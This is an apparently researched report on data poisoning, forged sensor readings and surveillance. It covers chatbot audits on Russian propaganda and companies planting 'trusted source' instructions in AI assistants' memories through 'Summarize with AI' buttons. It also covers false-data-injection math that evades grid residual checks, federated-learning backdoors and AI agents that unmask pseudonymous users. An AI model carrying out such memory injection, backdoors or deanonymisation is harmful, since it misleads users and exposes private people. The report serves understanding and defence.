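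In March 2025, NewsGuard's researchers Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. They tested 15 claims with three prompts each: one innocent, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that imitated a user with bad intentions. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked directly to Pravda articles, so those articles had certainly reached the chatbots through search. The chatbots cited only 92 articles, so the audit could not show, as NewsGuard announced, that all 3.6 million "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems".

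Alyukov and colleagues (2025) reached a very different figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each one from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% (34 answers) linked to a Pravda site. Most of those 34 also disputed the claim or called it unverified. They came from five prompts adapted from NewsGuard's and five on obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories. The other three prompts, about widely debunked claims, produced no links to the network.

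Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain these links better than deliberate grooming does. The pattern of links is good evidence that the chatbots were reading the articles during searches, but it gives little sign that the network had changed the models through training. Data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together, though, because someone who wants to manipulate a search would choose obscure subjects, where a few pages can dominate. The study can't show whether the network chose its subjects for that reason.

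Later audits have produced an equally wide range:

- The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported the claims, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).
- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard of recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods.
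- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, covers only claims that mainstream outlets had hardly mentioned.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe by far the largest audit, which used software to write questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | Main result |
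|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 45 | 450 | 33% repeated the false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 | 416 | 5% supported the false claim |
| NPR | 30 | 180 | About 75% debunked the false claim |
| GDI | Built from data voids | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. GDI looked for subjects on which Kremlin-aligned sites had little competition. Greene and Shapiro included many subjects that the world's press had covered, and found the lowest rates on ordinary questions about Ukraine. In a working paper cited by NPR, the political scientist Morgan Wack also found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

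The audits also count different things. GDI's 70% includes answers that reported a claim and then cast doubt on it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude Sonnet 5 presented it as true in 28% and Mistral Large in 48%. Multiplying these figures by the overall repetition rates shows that Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of similarly combining answers that endorse a claim with answers that question it, and criticise it for not publishing its full set of prompts. NPR counted muddled answers as failures.

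Chance affects the smaller audits too. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a village, the answers ranged from finding no evidence to a plain yes. Greene and Shapiro argue that asking a few models a few questions can't establish a general rate. Their own figure is the best available estimate for questions about the war in Ukraine, but an average over thousands of questions is a poor guide to the obscure subjects where planted pages work best.

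NPR also compared the tools with ordinary search engines. Chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search links did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google objected that the test questions were rare and unrepresentative. Nearly all these audits use such questions, so their percentages don't measure how often typical users encounter propaganda.

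One of GDI's experiments came close to the removal test. Researchers asked Claude questions with and without a list that excluded 191 websites from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, a modest effect would be easy to miss.

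If the result is real, Claude may not have learned the claims in training. It may have read them on other sites that repeated them. The research organisation ISD found that roughly 900 sites, including major news outlets, had linked to Pravda articles within a year. Just over 80% of the links it reviewed treated the articles as credible. Excluding the original publisher doesn't remove those copies and references.

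Developers can also keep the network out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the makers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, did this by blocking the network's domains. A chatbot built on such a model could still find the articles through a search.

### Commerce

Companies have begun planting instructions in AI assistants' memories to get their products recommended. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The prompts were typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

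Microsoft's researchers used a fictional website to show that an assistant could save such an instruction to its memory. They didn't report how many people clicked the real buttons, or whether assistants recommended any company more often as a result. Results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour it had seen. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on the advice of a manipulated assistant is hypothetical.

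Other companies write web pages that AI systems are likely to cite, a practice called generative engine optimisation. It can work, at least in tests. In earlier research cited by Guerra and colleagues, adding citations to fifth-ranked pages raised their presence in AI answers by up to 115%. Much of this is ordinary marketing, and the removal test doesn't distinguish it from deception. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. The memory prompts are easier to judge, because they did something the button's label concealed.

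### Protest

Some campaigners hope to make AI models so unreliable that people stop using them, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. The people behind Poison Fountain, the January 2026 project that feeds corrupted material to crawlers, say on the project's website that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that they want to damage it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports an anonymous source's unconfirmed claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

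A few of the project's documents have reached Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that they affected a trained model. So few documents could hardly do the general damage the project is meant to cause.

The Reddit group behind the false report of Donald Trump's death had more immediate success. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews. One of its posts claimed that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after the vice president bit him, and DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the date and cause for some time.

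The group created a data void by inventing an event. Trump is one of the most heavily covered people in the world, but no reporter had reason to write that he did not have rabies. DuckDuckGo has apparently corrected the answer since. The incident proves that the posts reached one search product, but not whether any model learned the story in training. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts obvious satire, but the summary repeated the claim without the absurd details that showed it was a joke.

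Artists have a narrower aim, which is to protect their work from AI systems that copy it. Tools such as Nightshade subtly change a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. Landymore mentions such software as a defence for artists but cites no case in which altered pictures changed a commercial image generator, so its protection against commercial developers is still only a claim.

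### Altering one's own data

An artist who uses such a tool alters her own picture, which a developer may then copy without asking her. People disagree about whether altering the picture counts as data poisoning.

The argument for calling it poisoning is that the artist deliberately altered training data to change what a system would learn. A model trained on the picture learns the same error whoever owned the picture, and a developer must do the same work to remove it. The harm can also reach people who took nothing, such as a programmer who has never copied anyone's work but receives faulty code from a model damaged by Poison Fountain.

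The case against the word "poisoning" rests on ownership and consent. The word suggests tampering with something that belongs to someone else, but the artist changed only her own picture and owed nobody a clean copy. On this view, the developer caused the problem by taking the picture without permission, and the alteration is closer to a lock than to an attack. Landymore notes that many people consider such scraping unethical or illegal, and that it has led to numerous copyright lawsuits.

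This report defines poisoned data by its purpose and effect, regardless of who owns it, so the altered picture counts. That doesn't mean the artist did anything wrong. Whether a protester acted wrongly depends partly on consent, and the answer may differ between protesters. The ownership argument is strongest for an artist who only wants to stop a model from imitating her. It is weaker for Poison Fountain, which distributes material made specifically to damage models that many other people use. The dispute hardly applies to the Reddit group, because its one demonstrated success was input manipulation, which misled people who were asking a search engine a question.

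## Connected devices and forged measurements

Unlike a chatbot, which reads pages written earlier, a power grid or traffic service relies on readings that arrive continuously, so its operator has little time to check them before acting. Most of the devices that send these readings are cheap and sit in places where strangers can tamper with them. An attacker who can imitate a device's messages doesn't even have to go near it.

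False readings normally stop affecting an operator's estimate soon after they end, because the operator keeps recalculating it from new readings. But they can cause physical damage in the meantime. In May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a 75,000-ton container ship, ran aground in the Red Sea after false satellite signals gave it the wrong position. It was stuck for more than five weeks, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026).

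### Forged readings that agree with each other

Operators expect some devices to fail, so they install more meters than they strictly need and compare the readings. Power companies do this to estimate the state of a transmission grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker could forge readings that pass the comparison. The standard model of the meters is

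z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that the operator wants to estimate, and e is the list of small meter errors. H is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each unknown on each reading. It depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

There are more readings than unknowns, so usually no value of x fits all of them exactly. The operator chooses the best-fitting estimate, x̂, and then calculates the residual:

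z − Hx̂

The operator compares the readings that arrived with the readings that the estimate implies. If the overall size of the difference exceeds a threshold, the operator concludes that at least one reading is bad.

Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors, a, to the readings. Most such lists make the residual larger. The exception is a list of the form a = Hc, where c is any set of changes to the unknowns, because these are exactly the changes the meters would report if the grid's true state had shifted by c. The best estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the residual is

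(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack doesn't change the residual, so the forged readings pass the check whenever the real ones would have. The attacker can make c as large as they like.

The simplest example has one unknown and three equally accurate meters that all measure it directly. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average:

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
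|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10, 10, 13 | 11 | −1, −1, 2 |
| 10, 13, 13 | 12 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 |

Raising one meter's reading to 13 moves the estimate to 11, but that reading then visibly differs from the other two. Raising all three readings to 13 moves the estimate to 13, and the readings still match.

Raising only two of the three readings can work just as well. A common way to clean up bad data is to discard the reading with the largest residual and calculate again. Here, that reading comes from the accurate meter. The operator would discard it and get an estimate of 13 from two forged readings that agree perfectly. Liu and colleagues note that power engineers already knew that several related errors could make a good meter look like the worst one.

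Extra meters therefore protect an operator only if their errors are independent. Three meters that share a password or a network connection may be little safer than one, because an attacker who gets into one can change all three.

### How many meters an attacker needs

Each unknown in a real grid affects only nearby meters, so an attacker does not need to alter the rest. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids, the smallest with 27 readings and the largest with 1,122. In every grid, altering four readings was enough to cause some undetectable error, which is 15% of the readings in the smallest grid and 0.4% in the largest.

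The number needed for an attack stayed the same as the collection grew, as with the 250 poisoned documents in pretraining, but here the reason is clear. A larger grid has more meters, but it also has more unknowns to measure. Distant meters add no check on a local substation, though more meters around it would make the attack harder.

Four meters were enough for an attacker who could pick the grid's weakest point and didn't mind what error resulted. Changing one chosen quantity in the largest grid took up to 27 meters, or just under 40 if all the other estimates had to stay the same. Changing ten quantities took between 55 and 140. An attacker who couldn't choose which meters to control did much worse. With a random 30% of the meters, the chance of finding any undetectable error was about 60% in the largest grid and 10% in the next largest.

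The attacker must also know H, which power companies keep secret, and alter the readings before the operator uses them. Liu and colleagues thought both were difficult but possible, since maps and satellite photographs show much of a grid's layout. They tested the attack only in simulation, on a simplified linear model of the grid. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) found that the residual check can also fail in the fuller, non-linear model if the forged readings obey the physical relations between power flows.

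An operator can prevent this without securing every meter. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) explains that protecting a well-chosen set of meters rules out undetectable attacks on particular quantities. In the three-meter example, one secure meter would be enough, as long as the operator trusts it when the other two disagree with it.

### False signals and a suspicious thermometer

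An attacker can also leave the devices alone and change what they measure. Civilian GPS signals usually carry no encryption or proof of origin, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with a stronger imitation. A ship's receiver then works normally but calculates a false position, and the ship broadcasts that position to others. Collecting data from more ships in the area doesn't help, because they all rely on the same signal.

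Raymaker and colleagues looked for such interference in the positions broadcast by more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged a ship if it seemed to be on land, travelling faster than 60 knots, or more than 5 km from where its recent course should have taken it. A single strange track could be due to a faulty transmitter or a crew hiding the ship's location, so the researchers looked for clusters of flagged ships. They found 31 persistent hotspots, and at least 22 had strong evidence of false GPS signals. One was where the MSC Antonia later ran aground in the Red Sea.

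The large volume of data helped the investigators here, because a handful of ships would not have been enough to tell interference from broken equipment. But their flags would have missed a signal that shifted ships' reported positions by less than 5 km, or shifted them slowly enough to look like normal sailing.

A suspected case of forged measurements in Paris involved a single thermometer. The temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle Airport's weather station jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The second jump, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C, took 12 minutes. The betting site Polymarket used the station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. People had staked about $1.4 million on those two days, and one trader made more than $21,000.

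After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentions a hair dryer, a lighter and a lucky coincidence as possible explanations. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the station's readings, so tampering for a bet could have endangered aircraft.

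A second thermometer some distance away would have made the spike easy to reject. Polymarket responded by switching to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, but each bet still depended on one station.

Checking that a message came from the right device would not have exposed the false ship positions, or the Paris readings if somebody heated the thermometer. The devices were genuine and correctly reported what reached their sensors.

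### Fake drivers in traffic maps

A traffic service has far more sources than a weather station, but it takes reports from anyone who runs the app. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested how fake drivers could affect Waze, a navigation app that had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013, in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*. Security researchers call such fake participants Sybils, and in this study they were programs that posed as phones in moving cars.

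On an empty road, one slow simulated car was enough to make Waze show a traffic jam. This worked on roads in several US states and in Canada. The researchers then sent slow and fast simulated cars down the same road to find out how Waze combined conflicting reports. The speed it displayed closely matched the formula

S = (M × larger group + A × smaller group) / all cars

where M is the speed of the larger group, A is the average speed of all the cars, and the other terms are numbers of cars. Suppose three real drivers are travelling at 65 mph on a highway. If an attacker adds two fake cars at 10 mph, the formula gives 56 mph and the road looks clear. With four fake cars it gives 20 mph, well below the 40 mph at which Waze marked a highway as congested.

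The attacker therefore has to outnumber the honest drivers, much as with a median. Dilution works here in the sense that a busy road takes more fakes than a quiet one. How much protection this gives depends on the price of each extra fake:

cost of the attack ≈ number of honest drivers × cost of one fake

Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated cars on one ordinary server, using 2% of its processing power and 11% of its memory. A simple program could register 1,000 accounts in a day. An attacker could therefore outnumber the drivers on a busy motorway almost as easily as those on a country lane.

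To avoid misleading real drivers, however, the researchers worked on empty rural roads, mostly in the middle of the night, and simulated the honest drivers too. Nobody demonstrated the attack on a busy motorway, and the results describe Waze as it was about a decade ago.

In a performance that the artist Simon Weckert made public in February 2020, a handcart carrying 99 second-hand smartphones moved slowly through Berlin, and the streets turned from green to red on Google Maps. j-mediaarts.jp's *Google Maps Hacks* describes the work. Each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020).

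Weckert said that the jam appeared only while the cart was moving along an otherwise empty street, and that a single car passing at normal speed cancelled it. If Google Maps had only counted phones, the 99 in the cart should have far outweighed the one car. It may have treated phones that moved together as one vehicle, but Google didn't explain this in its light-hearted reply. If Weckert's account is right, one real driver made the extra phones useless, even though each phone cost far more than a simulated car.

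Wang and colleagues proposed a way to detect simulated cars. Now and then, the service would have one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and another phone nearby report it. In tests on a highway, phones received the code 98% of the time when they were within 80 metres of each other, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. Over months, such meetings would link real drivers into one large network. Attackers could fake meetings between simulated cars, but could link those cars to real drivers only by driving around with phones they owned. If a thousand cars had only two or three links to the rest of the network, the service could flag them as likely fakes.

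The researchers tested this defence in simulations. Its drawback is that the service would have to keep a record of which drivers had been near each other.

### Models trained on device data

Forged readings can have a longer-lasting effect when an operator also trains a model on them. Such models are commonly used to detect intrusions. They learn from labelled examples to tell normal network traffic from attacks, and then monitor the devices' traffic for signs of an intruder.

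Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, trained four types of classifier on three public collections of IoT traffic. Two of them, random forests and gradient boosting, combine many decision trees. The others were logistic regression, which is a simple linear formula, and a neural network. The researchers then retrained the classifiers on data poisoned in four ways:

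| Poisoning | Change to the data | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Wrong labels in place of correct ones | Accuracy fell by up to 40%, with the largest losses in logistic regression and the neural network |
| Outlier injection | Extreme or noisy values | Large losses in the same two classifiers on one collection |
| Feature impersonation | Attack traffic altered to look normal | Sharp losses in the same two on one collection, little effect on the others |
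| Synthetic outliers | Invented abnormal examples | Moderate losses in logistic regression, little effect on the rest |

The two tree-based methods held up better, although label flipping hurt them as well.

Label flipping did the most damage, but it is hard to do from a hijacked device because somebody else usually decides whether to label the device's traffic as an attack. A hijacked camera could more easily disguise its attack traffic as normal, but this had little effect on two of the three collections. The loss of 40% therefore applies mainly to attackers who can change the labels.

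Wulnye and colleagues don't link the losses to the amount or share of poisoned data, so their results can't show whether more honest devices would dilute the poison. They also measured general damage, whereas an intruder may want only one kind of attack to go unnoticed. All their tests used recorded benchmark data, and they call for large-scale tests on live networks.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, devices send model updates instead of raw data. In each round, the server sends the current model to a selection of devices, each device trains it and returns its changes to the parameters, and the server applies the average of those changes. *FAROS* (2026) sets out the usual threat model for backdoors, in which the attacker controls a minority of the selected devices and can send any update from them, but can't see the other devices' data or interfere with the server.

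With plain averaging, one device may be enough to manipulate the shared model. Suppose there are ten devices, and the nine honest updates to one parameter add up to about zero. An attacker who wants to raise that parameter by 1 can send an update of 10, and the average will be about 1. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues used such an exaggerated update to replace the shared model with a backdoored one. This is model poisoning, because the attacker can write the update directly.

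A server can instead take the median of the updates for each parameter, or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values and averages the rest. Both rules limit how far an extreme update can move the result, as *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) explains. Another rule, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) compares these rules on a model that predicts the condition of aircraft engines. With six participants, one of them malicious, the results were:

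| How the server combined updates | Attack success rate | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 45.8% | 16.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 18.2% | 16.5 |
| Median | 11.6% | 16.5 |
| Krum | 3.4% | 18.9 |

Krum stopped the backdoor most often but made the predictions somewhat worse, perhaps because it ignores most of what the honest participants learned.

With four participants, plain averaging let the backdoor through 94.9% of the time. Adding two honest participants roughly halved that rate, though the result varied widely between runs. The rate fell because the attacker's share of the average dropped from a quarter to a sixth.

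When two of the six participants coordinated an attack in the same experiments, the prediction error rose to 84 with the trimmed mean and 37 with the median. The trimmed mean dropped only the highest and lowest values for each parameter, so when both attackers pushed a parameter the same way, one of their values still counted.

Other tests have been less encouraging. In *Secure-CHG* (2026), a backdoor in an image classifier worked 23.4% of the time with plain averaging and 20.3% with a trimmed mean. The paper's new defence reduced the rate to 9.4%. Under every method, the classifier was right on less than half of ordinary images, so these results may not hold for a model accurate enough to use. *When Does Trust Help?* reports that the standard rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean, did not stop strong targeted backdoors in federated intrusion detection.

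The results are mixed partly because honest devices differ. A thermostat in a hot country and one in a cold country will send different updates even if both work perfectly. If honest updates to a parameter range from −3 to 3, an attacker can send 3 every time without the value being an outlier. Small changes to many parameters can then add up to a backdoor. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that some robust rules work well when devices hold similar data but get worse when the data varies.

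The rules also require a limit on the number of malicious participants. An attacker who could enrol simulated devices as easily as fake drivers were added to Waze could exceed that limit and control the median. These experiments used small simulated groups, so they do not show how hard it would be to enrol that many fake devices in a commercial system.

### When the server can't see the updates

A device's update can reveal something about the private data used to produce it. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server but lets it calculate their sum. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes a widely used design in which each pair of devices agrees on a random number called a mask. One device adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together.

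Suppose devices A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 4. A and B share the mask 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 70:

| Device | Update and masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 50 + 20 | 72 |
| B | 3 − 50 + 70 | 23 |
| C | 4 − 20 − 70 | −86 |
| Sum | 2 + 3 + 4 | 9 |

The three numbers look random, but their sum is correct. If C is malicious and uses an update of 400 instead of 4, it sends 310 and the sum becomes 405. The server might detect that 405 is too high, but it couldn't identify which device was responsible. A more careful attacker would keep the sum within the normal range.

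The server also can't switch to a median, a trimmed mean or Krum, because these rules require the individual values and the server has only their sum. An operator who uses secure aggregation to protect participants' privacy is therefore left with the average, which is the easiest rule to attack. *CQSA* (2026) acknowledges that secure aggregation can limit a server's ability to detect malicious updates.

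Researchers are trying to get around the conflict with cryptography. *FORTA* (2025) describes schemes in which the server calculates how far apart the updates are without seeing them. The server then leaves out updates that are far from the rest and adds up the others. This would catch C's update of 400, but a backdoor update close to the honest ones would pass, as it can when the server sees every update.

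## How the same collections enable surveillance

Poisoning and forged measurements require an attacker to write to a collection, but surveillance only requires someone to read it. Discussions often confuse collecting data with using it to watch people and with leaking it. A carmaker may collect a car's location so that it can send help after a crash. It may also use those records to watch how the owner drives, sell them to someone who will, or store them so carelessly that a stranger can copy them. Watching and leaking both depend on collection but need different remedies, since stronger passwords can help prevent leaks but wouldn't stop a company from selling its records.

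### Four places and times

A single location record reveals little. Suppose a city has a million phones, and a record of one neighbourhood at one hour matches 1% of them, or 10,000 people. If a person's movements at different times were unrelated, the number of phones that matched k such records by chance would be

1,000,000 × 0.01^k

On average, two records would match 100 phones by chance, three would match one, and four would match 0.01, so a phone that matched all four would almost certainly belong to the right person.

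People from the same suburb often take the same train, so real movements are related and the number falls more slowly. But four points were still enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records, according to earlier research by de Montjoye and colleagues cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

Removing names from location records protects people very little. Matching a record to four places where someone was seen doesn't provide a name, but the phone's location at night usually gives a home address, and whoever saw the person may already know who they are.

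### Cars and fitness apps

General Motors (GM) offers OnStar, an emergency and navigation service for its cars. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM had used a misleading process to enrol drivers in OnStar and a feature called Smart Driver. GM recorded some cars' locations every three seconds, along with hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. It sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set rates or refuse cover. TechCrunch's *The FTC's data-sharing order against GM is finally settled* names LexisNexis and Verisk among the buyers. One driver complained to GM that "they said nothing about reporting it to a third party".

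GM settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC's final order bans GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' consent. The order still allows drivers to send their own data to an insurer in return for a discount, as the FTC noted in its replies to public comments.

A study by Northeastern University and Consumer Reports found that 19 of 21 major carmakers collected customers' private data and shared it widely (Smalley, 2026, *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says*). Of the 30 car apps in the study, 28 sent data to an advertising or analytics firm, and seven sent a name, email address or precise location to an outside company.

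Volkswagen's software subsidiary, Cariad, had stored movement data from about 800,000 electric cars in Amazon's cloud, where outsiders could easily reach it, according to Heise's *Stored in the cloud*. The magazine Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, revealed the leak in December 2024. For 460,000 of the cars, the data gave locations to within 10 cm, Techzine reports. The investigators could follow more than 30 Hamburg police cars and found the cars of two politicians.

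*Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (CarSifu, 2024) reports that the data had been exposed for months and included owners' contact details. Volkswagen said the leak did not affect passwords or payment data. *Unprotected VW Data Exposed Locations Of 800,000 EVs* (Alaniz, 2024) reports no sign that anyone malicious had found the data before Cariad closed the gap.

Users of the fitness app Strava publish their own exercise routes. In August 2026, Sky News reported that more than 1,300 of them had posted workouts from US military bases, according to the Russian site Life.ru. Anyone could have used these posts to learn about troop movements and the location of facilities in the Middle East. The Pentagon had warned of the danger seven years earlier, according to Vedomosti's *Данные фитнес-приложения Strava помогли Ирану отследить военных США* (2026).

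According to both Russian headlines, the data helped Iran, which is a stronger claim than that it could have helped. *How Iran may have used fitness apps, social media & online ads* (2026) summarises a later Los Angeles Times report, which cited security experts and the US military. According to that report, Iran learned the routines of US bases from fitness apps, social media and online advertising, then combined this with satellite images to choose targets. It is unclear how much the Strava routes contributed.

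### Putting a name to a pseudonym

People who post under a pseudonym often assume that nobody would spend hours working out who they are. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this cheaply. They found 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from their profiles. They then gave each edited profile to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

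People who link to their real names are probably less careful than those who want to stay hidden, so the researchers expect a lower success rate on ordinary pseudonymous accounts. They also tried the agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify them.

In a larger test, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner. A search program then picked the 100 accounts most similar to each profile, and other models compared them and gave the best match a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the matches were right, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method, which compared fixed lists of attributes such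 as cities and employers, found 0.1%.

In the experiments, the number of people in a collection affected how easily they could be identified much less than the amount of data about each one. When the researchers increased the number of accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people they identified fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%, with 90% of matches correct. In another test, they matched Reddit users' posts across different film forums. At the same precision, they identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

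### What a trained model gives away

A company that never sells or loses its records may still release a model trained on them. A model has memorised a passage if it gives the passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage.

The probability that a model writes a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a 99% chance, the model writes the whole passage about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, that falls to about 0.5%.

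A model can also reproduce text it has never seen, if the text is predictable. To account for this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the beginnings of similar Wikipedia passages from inside and outside its training set. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages from its training set and 1.84% of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorisation.

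They also found that a model can memorise text that nobody could extract in practice. Llama 3.1 70B's probability of generating some 50-token passages from books was as low as 10^−27. That was too high to be explained by the passages' predictability alone, but far too low for them ever to appear by sampling.

Commercial safeguards don't fully prevent the extraction of training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered varying amounts of book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all released in 2025. But books are a poor guide to the risk for private records. Memorisation increases with model size and repetition, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), and a private letter may appear only once in the training data, while passages from a famous book may appear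 on thousands of pages.

### Testing whether a record was in the training set

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training set. The answer can be sensitive even if the tester already has the record. For example, if a model was trained only on records of patients in a medical trial, membership can reveal a diagnosis.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence a single document leaves of having been in a model's training data. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B and compared the result with the developer's own model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents.

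The main test scored a document that appeared once in the training data above an unused document about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of unused documents, the test identified just 3.8% of the used ones.

Suppose someone runs this test on 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training set. It will flag about four of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 4% of the flagged documents will have been in the training set. A refined version, with separate thresholds for each source, caught 31.4% of the documents used in training. Both figures depend on having an almost identical model trained without the documents, which no real attacker would have.

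Repetition makes detection much easier. The test caught most research papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Testing a whole collection is also easier than testing one document. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers could detect training on the collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when they had only an earlier published version of the model for comparison. Post-training left 89% of the average effect in place.

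Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, also found that strong tests can work on pretrained models but have limited success in practical settings. Neither team tested models above one billion parameters, and larger models memorise more. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can poison the training data to reduce the accuracy of existing tests to well below random guessing.

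### Profiles as a guide for attackers

Attackers can also use collected data to choose targets and tailor messages to them. Lermen and colleagues cite experiments by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents gathered public information about people and wrote personalised phishing emails. The agents built comprehensive profiles of 88% of targets, and people clicked on the links as often as on those in emails by human experts. According to Cluley's *US Navy tells sailors and their families*, the US Navy told its whole workforce in August 2026 to clean up their social media profiles because adversaries might use them to learn where people live and when they are away.

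An attacker could use the same information for input manipulation, because a target's search history or job description would help them predict which questions a planted page should answer. The phishing experiments make this plausible, but they tested emails, not planted pages.

### Poisoned data that makes a model leak

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who can write to a training set can learn more about other people's records in it. In one experiment, the attacker has a photograph and wants to know whether a model was trained on it, so they add several copies to the training data, all with the same wrong label. If the correctly labelled original is also there, it contradicts the copies and has an unusually large effect on the model.

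The unpoisoned models were at least 99.98% confident that one photograph of a ship showed a ship, whether or not they had trained on it. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had trained on the original, and at most 2.4% for models that had not. Any model with confidence above 2.4% had therefore trained on the original.

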